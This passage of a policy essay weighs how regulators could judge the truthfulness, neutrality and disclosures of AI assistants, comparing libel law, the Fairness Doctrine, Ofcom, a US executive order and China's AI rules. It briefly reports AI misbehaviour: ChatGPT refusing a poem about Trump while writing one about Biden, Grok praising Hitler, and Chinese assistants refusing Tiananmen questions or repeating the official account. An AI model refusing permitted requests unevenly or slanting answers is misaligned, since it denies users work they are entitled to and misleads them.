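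Courts judge truth in every trial for perjury, libel or fraud, so the claim that government may never do so is too broad. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which the Washington Legal Foundation quotes against the FTC, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the justices accepted that the state may punish fraud.

Libel law offers a more useful limit, because it covers only statements that can be proved false. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerned a sports columnist who implied that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Supreme Court let the coach's case proceed because a court could establish whether he had lied. If the columnist had only called him a bad example to children, no evidence could have proved the remark false. A regulator that followed this rule could act against a secret payment or an answer that misstates the number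 of senators, but not against an answer for or against abortion rights. Explanations of Reagan's victory would remain difficult, because they combine provable claims with judgments about which causes mattered most.

### Four official standards

Governments have set standards of this kind before, with varying results.

| Standard | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Fairness Doctrine (1949–1987) | Radio and television stations | Coverage of controversial public issues, with a reasonable opportunity for opposing views |
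| Ofcom's "due impartiality" | Broadcasters with a UK licence | Impartiality that is adequate or appropriate to the subject and type of programme |
| Executive Order 14319 (2025) | Companies that sell language models to the US government | Truthful answers to factual questions, and no manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas" |
| China's generative AI rules (2023) | Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public | Adherence to "core socialist values" |

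The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforced the Fairness Doctrine, generally trusted a station's judgment unless it was unreasonable. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the doctrine, largely because there weren't enough broadcast frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The doctrine helped viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, challenge a television station that had promoted segregation and shut out Black viewpoints, and the station eventually lost its licence. But officials also abused the doctrine. Bill Ruder, who served in the Kennedy administration, later admitted to a strategy to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until controversial programmes became too expensive.

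By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine made stations avoid controversy. In 1987 Congress passed a bill to preserve the doctrine, but Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abandoned the doctrine that August. In the veto message, which Szóka and colleagues quote, Reagan said that the First Amendment promotes a diversity of viewpoints in the public forum as a whole, not in each outlet. The argument that scarce frequencies justify regulation doesn't apply easily to AI, since a new company needs a lot of money and computing power but no frequency.

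Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, doesn't require equal time for each side, but it still has to decide which questions are controversial. In 2008 it ruled on Channel 4's broadcast of *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that denied that humans were causing global warming. Ofcom decided that the cause of the warming was largely settled. Its impartiality rules cover only matters of political controversy and current policy, so Channel 4 didn't have to include the other side for most of the film. The last part, on climate policy in developing countries, did concern a live controversy, and Ofcom found that it broke the rules.

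Ofcom applies a separate accuracy rule to news. In 2018 it ruled that the BBC had broken this rule by failing to challenge former minister Nigel Lawson's false claims about the climate on a news programme. A regulator of AI answers would likewise need separate rules for accuracy and balance. It would also need a way for companies to appeal. In 2025 a court overturned two of Ofcom's decisions against the channel GB News. But Ofcom judges individual programmes that anyone can watch, and nobody could review billions of private AI conversations this way.

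Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies to AI that the government buys. It lists ideas that President Trump objects to, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance is much milder. It directs agencies to obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable use rules and model descriptions, and to give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask about a model's instructions and its results on bias tests. The guidance sets no score that a model must reach to count as neutral.

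Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that the government, as a customer, may be entitled to set such terms, but they object when the FTC applies similar ideas to products for the public. The two policies could also interact badly. In June 2026 the government proposed a purchasing regulation that would require contractors' models to be neutral and nonpartisan. If companies then told the public that their models were neutral, the FTC might treat this as a marketing promise. Szóka and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a statement the government demanded is little evidence of what consumers want.

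China's government makes no attempt to be neutral. Its 2023 rules forbid content that threatens state power or the socialist system, and a 2024 technical standard sets numerical thresholds for compliance. A developer must test its system on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The system must refuse at least 95% of the questions that the developer has marked for refusal. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by avoiding politics. Chinese assistants commonly either refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 or repeat the official account. These rules are far more precise than the FTC's, which may reduce companies' uncertainty but doesn't make the rules fair.

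### Narrower rules

The FTC could limit itself to specific claims that evidence can refute. It has already done this in the AI industry, where it accused the company Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in independent tests. It can even do so for books. Szóka and colleagues describe a case against the publisher Agora, which advertised a diabetes guide as having "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of the guide was entirely about diet. In 2020 a court let the FTC pursue that claim but declined to judge the guide's medical theories.

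This approach largely avoids the four objections. Officials have less room for error or favouritism, the company chose the claim, and a cautious company can change its advertising without changing its answers. But a company can avoid scrutiny by promising nothing, so the approach wouldn't protect people from a company with vague advertisements and a hidden agenda.

Disclosure rules could cover that gap. Mill thought the state could require sellers to label poisons, since any buyer would want to know that a product is poisonous. But a poison label states a fact, whereas the FTC's notice would require a company to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. Public Knowledge and its co-authors suggest requiring factual disclosures instead, such as a model's standing instructions. Those instructions already exist, so the company wouldn't have to write a statement against itself. In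 a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind.

Grok shows what such a rule might achieve. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the "white genocide" episode. When Grok praised Hitler two months later, outsiders could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But published instructions don't show what a developer did in post-training, and many of the leanings described earlier probably come from post-training or from the training text.

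The Washington Legal Foundation predicts that companies would put disclaimers on everything, as businesses in California do with cancer warnings, until people stopped reading them. This is a serious problem for a general notice that an assistant may have hidden aims, but less so for a requirement to publish the assistant's actual instructions, because a company couldn't comply by copying a standard sentence.

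FDD wants AI assistants to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by an adversarial government. It points out that nobody would have to rule on whether the material was true, but someone would still have to decide which governments are adversaries. FDD names Turkey and Qatar among the countries that use propaganda to influence AI, but Turkey belongs to NATO and Qatar hosts a large American air base. Labeling all state-funded media, including America's own, would require less political judgment, although the BBC would get the same label as Russia's RT.

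Finally, a regulator could test whether a company applies its own rules consistently. In early 2023, users noticed that ChatGPT would write an admiring poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. A tester can find such differences by swapping the names in hundreds of requests, without deciding which politician deserves a poem. But the tester must decide which cases are alike. If only one of two candidates has a criminal conviction, an assistant that mentions it is not inconsistent. Public Knowledge and its co-authors think that today's benchmarks are too flawed for the government to require, and would use them to check companies' voluntary claims. Starting with voluntary claims seems right, because a company that publishes its test cases lets its critics propose better ones before any official has to choose between them.
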